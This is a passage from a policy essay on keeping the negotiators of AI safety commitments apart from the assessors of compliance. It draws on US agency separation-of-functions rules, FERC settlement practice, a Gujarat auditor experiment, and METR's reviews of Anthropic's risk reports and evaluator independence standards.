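The choice is harder if the 3 assessors cannot sell. The 2 remaining assessors could decide by themselves and report any disagreement, or they could add a specialist who advised on one term and abstains on it. I expect the two-person panel to be safer for judging whether something is "adequate", where a drafter's memory could most distort the judgment, and the specialist to be acceptable for assessing a test score far from 20%.

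## Separating the negotiators from the assessors

Recusal works only if somebody notices each conflict as it arises and acts on it. An organisation can instead decide in advance that the people who negotiate a commitment will not judge whether anyone has kept it. This is a separation of functions, in which one body does both jobs but gives them to different people. American federal agencies have had to follow a version of this rule since 1946.

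### The rule in American agencies

Many federal agencies accuse companies of breaking rules and then decide whether they did. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this but limits who may help with the decision. Under section 554(d), now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part in deciding that case or a "factually related" one, or advise the people who decide it. The employee may still appear as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings, where the other side can respond.

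The Act also protects the official who hears the evidence. That official may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, and may not discuss a disputed fact with anyone unless all parties have notice and a chance to take part. The same official normally has to write the first decision, so a superior cannot assign that decision to someone more accommodating.

Under such a rule, the analyst who proposed the 20% threshold could explain to the assessors what the test measures, with the developer present, but could not join their discussion of how to interpret a score of 19%.

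The Act names investigators and prosecutors but not negotiators, and it applies only where another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. It exempts decisions on initial licences and utility rates. It also exempts decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections", presumably because these leave little to argue about. That exemption would not cover a finding on the developer's test score of 19%, because the assessor also has to decide what "scores below 20%" means.

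The most important exception is for agency heads, who may approve an accusation and later rule on it because Congress gave them both powers. Their staff may not do both, and most readers of the Act think the heads may not take advice from employees who argued one side. By analogy, the director of an evaluation firm could approve the terms of a commitment and later sign the compliance finding, as long as the negotiators did not advise on the finding, though the director would still have a stake in the terms.

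### Settlement judges at the energy regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees rates for interstate electricity and pipelines. When a company and its customers disagree about a rate, FERC can appoint a settlement judge to lead negotiations. Under FERC's *Statement of Administrative Policy on Separations of Functions* (2002), the settlement judge is never the presiding judge, who hears the case if the talks fail, and the two judges may not discuss the case. The presiding judge therefore has not heard anyone's offers, which should prevent the kind of anchoring that Wistrich and colleagues found in judges who had heard offers. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advised agencies on procedure, noted in 1988 that the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission also used settlement judges who did not preside.

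FERC's trial staff argue cases at hearings and also negotiate settlements. Once FERC sets a case for a hearing, trial staff may not advise the commissioners on it, even after the hearing ends, because FERC assumes they have a "will to win". The commissioners' advisers may brief trial staff on policy, but trial staff may not share their views on the case with the advisers. An adviser who joins the trial team may not return to advising on that case.

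A footnote in the policy comes closest to addressing monitors who helped negotiate the commitments they assess. It treats the compliance phase of a case as factually related to the original proceeding, so trial staff who negotiated in the original case may not advise the commissioners on compliance. Specialists who join a mediation face a similar restriction unless the parties agree to lift it.

FERC does not count a later rate case about the same company, or the renewal of a dam's licence, as related. The restriction therefore applies to the commitment rather than the company. Under such a rule, an analyst who negotiated a promise about one AI model could not judge that promise, but could judge a new promise about the next model. This would work badly if the new promise reused the analyst's 20% threshold. FERC concedes that its definition is narrow, but argues that a broader one could interfere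 with its work because its cases overlap so much.

FERC also separates these roles late in a case. In 2002 an investigator could negotiate a settlement with a company suspected of a violation and then advise the commissioners on whether to accept it, as long as FERC had not set the matter for a hearing. FERC revisited these contacts in its *Ex Parte Contacts and Separation of Functions* (2008). The current rule, in eCFR's *Off-the-Record Communications; Separation of Functions*, extends the bar on such contacts to cases that grow out of an investigation, but only once the Commission opens a formal proceeding. FERC settles most matters on paper, without the kind of hearing that triggers the bar, so it has some control over when its staff must separate.

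None of these documents compares the decisions of separated and unseparated staff. FERC's experience shows that a technical agency can keep its staff separated for decades, but it doesn't show how much bias the separation removes.

### Getting the negotiators' knowledge across

Completely separating the assessors from the negotiators would leave the assessors with only the text of the commitments. Earlier calculations suggested that an outsider needs only part of a participant's extra knowledge to judge as well as the participant does, so a good handover matters a great deal. The negotiators can pass on what they know through a drafting record, worked examples and testimony.

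#### A drafting record

FERC has required a simple version of a drafting record. Under eCFR's *Conferences, Settlements, and Stipulations*, anyone who files a settlement offer must attach a separate explanatory statement. FERC's *Certification of Uncontested Settlement to the Commission* (2018) provides an example. PacifiCorp, an electricity company, filed a settlement on 31 January 2018, and trial staff filed comments supporting it 20 days later. In March a judge sent the commissioners the agreement, the explanatory statement and the comments.

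FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025) has since called the explanatory statement "largely duplicative" of the settlement and set the requirement to expire on 5 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it. This is a fair criticism of a record that only paraphrases the agreement. A useful record would contain what the agreement leaves out, such as the attacker the negotiators had in mind and the wordings they considered and dropped.

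Both sides should sign the record along with the commitment, before anyone knows how the model will score. If they disagree about what "adequate" means, they will find out while they can still change the word. The record should leave out the figures each side demanded during the negotiation. An assessor needs to know that the parties dropped a limit on internal use, but not that somebody once asked for safeguards that stop 99.9% of attacks.

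A signed record limits the harm from private and selective memory, but it does less to limit bias that both sides share. If the developer and the negotiators all want the agreement to look successful, they can write a generous record together.

#### Worked examples

Examples help most with cases near the line, where the wording alone gives an assessor too much freedom. The parties to the invented commitment could attach these:

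| Invented facts | Agreed result |
|---|---|
| The model scores 19.5%, with a margin of error of 3 points | Term (a) met, because the measured score counts |
| The developer offers a "preview" to 50,000 customers | This is a release |
| The developer's own staff use the model before the test | This is not a release |
| Safeguards stop 97 of 100 known attacks, but retraining on 300 examples removes them | Term (b) not met |

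The examples bind an assessor who might otherwise favour one reading. But drafters tend to choose examples they already agree on, and the next dispute may not resemble any of them.

#### Negotiators as witnesses

When the record and the examples don't answer a question, the assessors can openly ask the negotiators. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this by letting staff who are excluded from a decision testify. The Transportation Department's *Separation of functions* rule explains why the assessors should not ask privately: staff who argued a case should not privately give decision-makers advice or even "factual materials".

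The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lets a participant in mediation reveal what was said if it bears on the resulting agreement's meaning or enforcement. FERC gives the mediator no such exception, in order to keep mediation frank, so the mediator must usually stay silent unless everyone consents. If a monitor mediated the AI commitment, the assessors should therefore question the developer and the other party first.

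Testimony lets the developer challenge the negotiator's memory, but it doesn't correct a sincere mistake that nobody can disprove. An assessor may also defer too readily to a witness who knows the test better than anyone else involved.

FERC makes one exception, which lets trial staff privately explain a settlement to the commissioners' advisers if no party contests it, because there is no longer a dispute. In *Certification of Uncontested Settlements by Settlement Judges*, FERC also let settlement judges forward such agreements to the Commission themselves. Copying this exception would be risky for promises made to the public, because agreement among the negotiating parties does not mean that the people those promises protect would accept a lenient reading.

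### Fixing the criteria before the results

A few borderline answers can decide whether the hypothetical model passes its test. The assessors can fix the questions, the number of attempts, the permitted tools and the grading rules before testing starts, to keep a monitor from grading those answers to suit its expectations. Two people can then grade the answers without knowing which model produced them or how many correct answers would delay the release.

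The safeguards need similar rules. The assessors might list the attacks they will try, the money and time an attacker may spend, and the records the developer must hand over. They should also say what happens if evidence is missing. Otherwise, whether a monitor treats a missing log as an oversight or as concealment may depend on how much they trust the developer.

Fixed criteria limit selective attention because the assessor can't decide what matters after seeing the results, but they don't correct a bad criterion. If the 20% test doesn't measure the danger, grading it strictly and accurately won't fix that. The developer may also train its model to do well on that test.

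The assessors therefore need a way to admit new evidence. They could accept it from anyone but record why it matters before checking how it affects the result. If they come to doubt the test, they can report both that the developer met term (a) as written and that the test is no longer a good measure. Assessors who did not choose the test will find this easier to write.

### Other people to check the finding

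A second reviewer with no earlier involvement can catch the first assessor's idiosyncratic reading or attachment to the first draft. But they will catch much less if they start from the first assessor's conclusion and chosen evidence, which is a weakness of the World Bank's reviews of its own projects. It is better to give the reviewer the raw records and ask for a written view before showing them the draft.

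How the two assessors handle disagreement also matters. Suppose each is like the ordinary outsider in the signal-detection model and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Breaches missed | Compliant developers wrongly faulted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 42% | 22% | 0.42 |
| Breach if either finds one | 17% | 38% | 0.41 |
| Breach only if both find one | 66% | 5% | 0.43 |
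| The two combine their evidence | 31% | 18% | 0.33 |

Counting the assessors' votes barely changes the loss, because each voting rule reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Combining their evidence reduces both kinds, and in the model it raises *d*, which measures how well the assessors can distinguish breaches from compliance, from 1 to √2 (about 1.41). Real assessors read many of the same records and trained in the same few places, so they would make some of the same errors and the gain would be smaller.

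*Rotation* limits the friendships and the stake in past findings that an assessor develops by reviewing the same developer for years. But it doesn't prevent self-review if the monitor that negotiated the commitment does the first three reviews before being replaced. Rotation also discards knowledge of the developer. A panel of three could replace one member after each review, so that two members always have experience with the case.

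Publishing a monitor's reasons makes it harder for the monitor to protect its reputation by hiding a mistake, if readers can compare those reasons with the evidence. It helps much less if the developer has redacted the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative. Publishing reasons also doesn't remove sincere bias in how the monitor selects facts.

An *appeal* gives the case to someone who has not defended the original finding. Usually, though, only the developer has a reason to appeal, and it will not contest a mistaken finding in its favour. The assessors then know that only severe findings can embarrass them, which may make them lenient. The parties could correct this by letting a regulator or public-interest group appeal too, and by sending the appeal panel a random sample of findings in the developer's favour.

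### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental test of a redesigned monitoring system included random checks. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran this test with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to commission yearly environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

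The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. In the comparison group, the old system continued. In the other, they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
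- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For particulates, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but back-checks showed that 59% did.

Auditors in the redesigned system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems behaved differently in each, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution in response to the stricter auditing, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

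These are large effects on real inspections, and random assignment makes them hard to attribute to other causes. But the reform combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the back-checks. The experiment tested how factories chose and paid their auditors, and did not test the effect of auditors having helped negotiate the limits.

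The experiment therefore supports separation only indirectly. A firm could separate its negotiators from its assessors and still favour the developer if the developer chose and paid it. Pollution readings are also more like the 20% test than a judgement about whether safeguards are "adequate", so back-checks would probably improve findings about the test score more than findings about the safeguards.

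### From signing to a breach finding

Suppose six organisations can run the test in the invented commitment. Before negotiations begin, the developer and the other party reserve one to assess compliance, one to provide a second reviewer, and one to provide the appeal panel. A fourth advises on the terms. The developer pays the whole cost into a fund that another body manages, so none of the three reserved organisations depends on the developer for payment.

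When both sides sign the commitment, they also sign the drafting record and the four worked examples. The advising firm hands over its notes on the test and stops discussing the case with the assessors. During the next month, the assessors send both sides written questions, such as how much money an attacker may spend on retraining. The two sides agree on $10,000 and add it to the record. The assessors have slightly influenced the commitment by asking for a missing figure, but they have not proposed one.

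In month eight, the assessors publish their grading rules and give the developer a list of the records they will need. In month nine, the developer offers a "preview" of its model to 200,000 customers. Two graders, who do not know which model they are grading, score it at 19%. Under the first worked example, the measured score counts, so the developer has met term (a), even though the margin of error extends to 22%.

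The safeguards block 97 of 100 attacks on the published list. The assessors then spend $4,000 retraining the model on 300 examples, and the safeguards stop working. In their draft, the assessors find that the developer released the model without adequate safeguards.

The developer has 20 days to comment and the other party has until day 30 to reply, which are FERC's default periods for comments on a settlement. The developer argues that a preview is not a release, and that everyone in the talks was worried about ordinary users, not skilled attackers. The analyst from the advising firm remembers a long discussion of skilled attackers. Both submit statements and can respond to each other's.

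Under the signed examples, a preview counts as a release and safeguards that fail after retraining are not adequate, so the assessors do not have to decide whose memory is better. If the examples had not covered retraining and the two statements had conflicted, the assessors should have reported that they could not determine compliance with term (b).

Meanwhile, the second reviewer studies the raw records and writes down a view before seeing the draft. The reviewer agrees about the preview but notices that one of the 300 retraining examples came from the test. The assessors repeat the retraining without it and get the same result. On day 45 they publish a finding that the developer met term (a) but breached the commitment by not meeting term (b). They attach the statements, explain why the examples settled the dispute, and give the analyst no advance access to the finding.

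The developer then has 20 days to appeal, and the panel has another 30 to decide. Nobody on the panel took part in the talks or the assessment. Whoever imposes consequences, such as withdrawing the preview, does so separately and cannot alter the finding.

### What separation costs

In this example, the final decision can come up to 95 days after the draft. If the developer can keep the preview open until the appeal ends, 200,000 customers will have had a model with removable safeguards for more than three months. The commitment could instead require the developer to withdraw the model as soon as the assessors publish their finding. If the finding were mistaken, the developer would then have to keep the model withdrawn until the panel corrected it.

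Separation also requires more people. Three negotiators, three assessors, a second reviewer and a panel of three make ten specialists, whereas a single team of three or four might have done all the work. The example used four of the six qualified organisations, so consulting more of them on the draft could have left too few for the three later roles.

Separation wastes some expertise even when there are enough people. The analyst who designed the test may be the best person to notice that the model often refused to answer, but can no longer sit with the assessors as they examine the results. FERC tries to limit this loss by allowing staff to combine functions if this improves its understanding and the parties still get a fair decision. Future trial staff may advise freely until a case goes to a hearing, because FERC thinks they do not yet want to win. Separation may also make drafting worse,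 since mediators in the experiment by McGillicuddy and colleagues were less involved when someone else would make the ruling.

Separating the negotiators from the assessors has drawbacks, and it achieves very little if both teams answer to the same superior. An assessor who has never met the negotiators may still know which finding would embarrass the director who approved the terms, and that knowledge can affect the draft even if the director says nothing.

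Agencies have only partly solved this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Separation of functions* rule, like the Administrative Procedure Act, prevents investigators from supervising the judge. But FERC allows a supervisor of trial staff to discuss a case with the commissioners until that supervisor takes part in it. FERC's policy also cites a court decision about two housing officials who helped investigate and prosecute a case in Washington, then supervised the official hearing a Chicago case about an affiliated organisation. The court found no violation because the cases concerned different housing and different agreements.

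In *Separation of Functions at FERC*, Melton (1984) examined a reorganisation that moved the office responsible for drafting FERC's opinions into the General Counsel's office. An organisation chart can show two teams without showing how independent either is. It is more useful to know who hires the assessors, who sets their pay and budget, and who can edit their report. For the invented commitment, the firm's board could take over those decisions from a director who had approved the terms. In a firm of 20 people who all work closely with the director, even that would probably not be enough, and the assessors should come from outside the firm.

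## AI evaluators who helped shape company safety policies

The evaluation nonprofit METR is the closest real counterpart to the invented monitor. It helped originate the kind of safety policy that AI developers now publish, and has advised companies on their own versions. It now reviews whether one of those companies, Anthropic, has assessed its risks properly, and it negotiated the terms of its access with Anthropic.

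### What METR did before it became a reviewer

METR says it prototyped a way for developers to scale their planned safeguards to their models' measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for originating the framework and for helping with the commitments, particularly those on testing whether a model can act autonomously.

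METR continued to advise companies on their safety policies after it began conducting reviews. In a November 2025 progress report, it listed this advice among its projects and reported that it had reviewed an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2025).

| What METR did | Public evidence | What METR might want to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tying safeguards to measured capabilities | METR and Anthropic both say so | The reputation of the idea |
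| Advised companies on their own policies | Both acknowledge it in general terms | Particular thresholds and tests |
| Negotiated access and publication terms | Press reports, and statements in the reviews themselves | Its claim to have seen enough to judge |

METR's advice to companies creates the most serious self-review threat of the three and the hardest to assess. METR's general idea resembles the Dutch advice on a planning law, which the European court accepted. Its advice on Anthropic's policy could be closer to the Luxembourg advice on milk quotas, depending on which clauses it covered. Readers cannot learn from a general acknowledgement which terms METR argued for or whether it got them.

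### From research partner to reviewer

METR used to deny that it was monitoring anyone. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), its founder Beth Barnes wrote that people should not consider METR to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The statement was candid, because the companies would have benefited from having the work called an audit. An organisation that does not expect to judge compliance has little reason to keep its policy advice separate from its evaluations.

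By November 2025, METR was planning to assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems and to combine the results into regular industry-wide reports. It has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, though the amount of evidence varied widely between reviews.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials |
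| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, among other things |
| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February risk report | Extra non-public materials, and some information from an earlier review |
| October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August risk report | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews |

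In the October 2025 review, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. These reviews mostly assess whether Anthropic's reasoning about risk is sound, rather than whether its conduct follows its policy. The November 2026 review comes closest to a compliance finding because it addresses whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in the company's policy.

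METR handled the problem of reviewing its own advice fairly well in the spring of 2026. For the March review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report dated 11 February and then a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both assessments, with an appendix on how they differed. METR did the same in May. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before and after Anthropic made changes.

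The May review also gives slight evidence against leniency. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reviewer that wanted to praise the changes it had prompted could have softened its verdict, though a reviewer that had suggested nothing might have been harsher still.

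METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies one assessment to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the risk from misaligned AI agents inside each company. Comparing the results could show whether advising a company makes METR lenient. If it does, the companies METR advised most should come out better than their evidence deserves. To check this, an outsider would need to know how much METR had advised each company and judge the four sets of evidence independently.

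### Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold that METR examined in November as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point and invited METR to examine the claim.

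Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since the previous report. If METR commented on the new wording before Anthropic adopted it, METR was applying a threshold it had helped shape. Otherwise, METR had contributed only the general idea of having thresholds.

METR examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the evidence, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code written, internal documents on research by AI systems, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor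 received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic could refuse requests for information and did so in a few cases. Two of its researchers met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably improved the assessment, but it also means the company under review prepared some of the evidence. An evaluator that had never advised Anthropic would have faced the same problem.

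#### How METR reached a factor of two

In its main analysis, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. But the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

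Some of the other evidence was much weaker. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait days for a training run to finish.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and they subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it.

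Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold could depend on the 80% figure. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level. On these central estimates, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if it counts all acceleration, but not if it counts only the acceleration caused by AI. Rodriguez's description fits the second reading better. METR's uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so a reviewer could defend either answer, as the hypothetical monitor could with a score of 19%.

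METR formally found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold with the models it had on 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, writing that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She may have been describing the position in the autumn rather than in July, but the two statements also show how wide a range of likelihoods "plausible" can cover.

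#### The private report and the redactions

Access to the private risk report let METR make a criticism that no outsider could have made. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

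METR then faced the same difficulty in its own report. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress, and even its detailed description of the data it had seen, from the full assessment of about 100 pages. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

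Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable but also convenient for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Scripps News.

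The redactions make METR's earlier involvement more important because readers can't repeat the analysis without the redacted evidence. They have to judge the reviewer instead, and METR's history of advising companies is relevant to that judgment.

### What an unfavourable finding shows

The November review is evidence against strong leniency by METR, especially since METR published it just before Anthropic's planned share sale. But it does not prove that METR's judgement was unaffected by its earlier role, because it is a single case and no reviewer without METR's history has published a judgement of the same evidence. For the same reasons, we cannot calculate Δ, the difference that taking part makes to the chance of an adverse finding.

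A rough calculation shows how little one finding can reveal about whether a monitor is lenient or severe. Suppose a reader thinks METR is equally likely to be lenient, even-handed or severe. Given the evidence at Anthropic, each type of monitor would have some chance of reporting that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These chances are invented for illustration.

| Type of monitor | Probability before the finding | Chance of reporting a plausible crossing | Probability after the finding |
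|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 33% | 40% | 19% |
| Even-handed | 33% | 80% | 37% |
| Severe | 33% | 95% | 44% |

The finding makes it less likely that METR was lenient, but more likely that it was severe. METR has some reason to be severe because it exists partly to give the world early warnings about AI, which it thinks are needed, and a warning from Anthropic's own files supports that mission. However, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, a tendency to notice what they expected would have pulled them away from the conclusion they reached.

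A finding against Anthropic also doesn't discredit METR's own work. If a company crosses a threshold and an evaluator notices, thresholds seem useful and the people who proposed them look good. METR would have more to lose by reporting that nobody can measure the threshold well enough to use it, or that companies cross their thresholds and carry on as before. The estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 partly support the view that this threshold is too hard to measure. METR deserves credit for publishing them, but its headline conclusion was still a rate about twice the earlier one.

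A second evaluator could provide the missing comparison. Anthropic could give the private report and METR's evidence, under the same confidentiality terms, to an organisation that never advised it on its policy, and ask that organisation to reach its own conclusion before reading METR's. Commercial secrecy would be a weak objection, because Anthropic has already shown the material to one outside group. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, but this cannot serve as the comparison because Anthropic is the company under review.

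### METR's embedded team at Anthropic

The November reviews began before Anthropic agreed to a more ambitious arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, says that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

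METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

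The agreement limits redactions to a few categories and lets METR object to them publicly, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This is a clear improvement on the November reviews, in which Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also said its report would openly describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Because METR negotiated that access, this commitment will be hardest to keep if the access proves inadequate.

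Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes a barrier inside METR that prevents researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets and could also keep METR's policy advisers away from the findings. But it does not stop someone who once advised on Anthropic's policy from joining the embedded team. It also means that colleagues who cannot see the evidence cannot properly check the team's conclusions.

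Anthropic requires its evaluators to have deep expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The requirements, as Clubic reports them, do not address whether an evaluator helped write the policy it assesses.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiner. Financial regulators can also usually impose penalties, while METR can only publish.

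The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in a weaker position because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Whatever Anthropic intends, this creates a self-interest threat rather than a self-review threat, because SecureBio has a reason to avoid annoying the company.

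*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, recommends that outside auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. The lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance is a time-limited audit of an AI system, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. METR's embedded team is a step towards continuous checking. Better access makes it harder for Anthropic to mislead METR, but it doesn't reduce any attachment METR may have to its own earlier advice.

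### How OpenAI's terms compare

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. It had said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest.

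| Arrangement | Developer's approval needed to publish? | What the developer can redact | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | Anthropic could veto publication | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
| METR's November 2026 reviews of Anthropic | METR could state its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | That they exist, and whether findings depend on them |
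| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Covered by the approval | Covered by the approval |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Some information | It can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories | It can challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI's stated practice, October 2026 | Not for the full text, according to OpenAI | Confidential information | Whether there were major ones |

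OpenAI's stated practice looks less protective than Anthropic's top tier. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, whereas Anthropic has to cite a narrow category. A right to disclose "major" redactions could also lead to disputes about which ones are major. But a company's description of its usual practice is not a contract, and some evaluators may have negotiated better terms.

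Reuters also reported that the two companies were worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. One proposal would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would limit leaks, but because there are few qualified evaluators, a developer could be forced to choose one that had advised on its policy if the others were busy elsewhere.

In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, one of OpenAI's main rivals part-owns a company that assesses it. The obvious risk is that Goodfire will assess OpenAI too harshly, since a rival might benefit from a damaging report. However, Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public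 announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### The evaluators' own standard of independence

Evaluators have written their own rules about such conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. METR contributed to AEF-1 and includes the standard's checklist in some reports, so readers judge METR's independence by a standard it helped to write.

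As quoted by Bak-Coleman, section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer have had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist has more specific questions, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman thinks these questions leave large gaps. The employment question is in the present tense, so it misses people who recently left the developer, used to consult for it or hope to join it. He gives three examples:

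- One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's report on the four developers, including OpenAI. His recent job does not appear in that report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on persuasion risks and contributed to its published account of GPT-4o's safety. He later co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o's behaviour around mental health for the evaluator Transluce.

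The job talks are the most awkward example for METR, because the evaluator might have wanted to please a future employer. In its defence, METR seems to have disclosed the conflict, since Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. This fits METR's statement that it tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses any that remain. Taking the evaluator off the assessment would have been safer, because the earlier experiments give little reason to think that readers can correct for a conflict just by knowing about it.

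Hewitt's case is the closest to self-review. He contributed to OpenAI's account of a model and then helped evaluate the same model. But he worked on persuasion in the first job and mental health in the second, so he was not necessarily judging his own conclusions. If Transluce had questioned OpenAI's claims about persuasion in its report, the conflict would have been much more serious.

Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting a developer's competitor control an evaluator as long as the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor owns. He contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing drug maker join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The same rule would suit a monitor that helped write a commitment.

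Some of Bak-Coleman's criticism is a little unfair, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a job offer or a past consulting contract, even without a specific question about them. But that duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, which people do badly, so he has a good case for more specific questions. The Forum's supporters have offered only a limited reply. After he described the Forum's ties to the AI industry in an earlier post, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1, which he found unconvincing.

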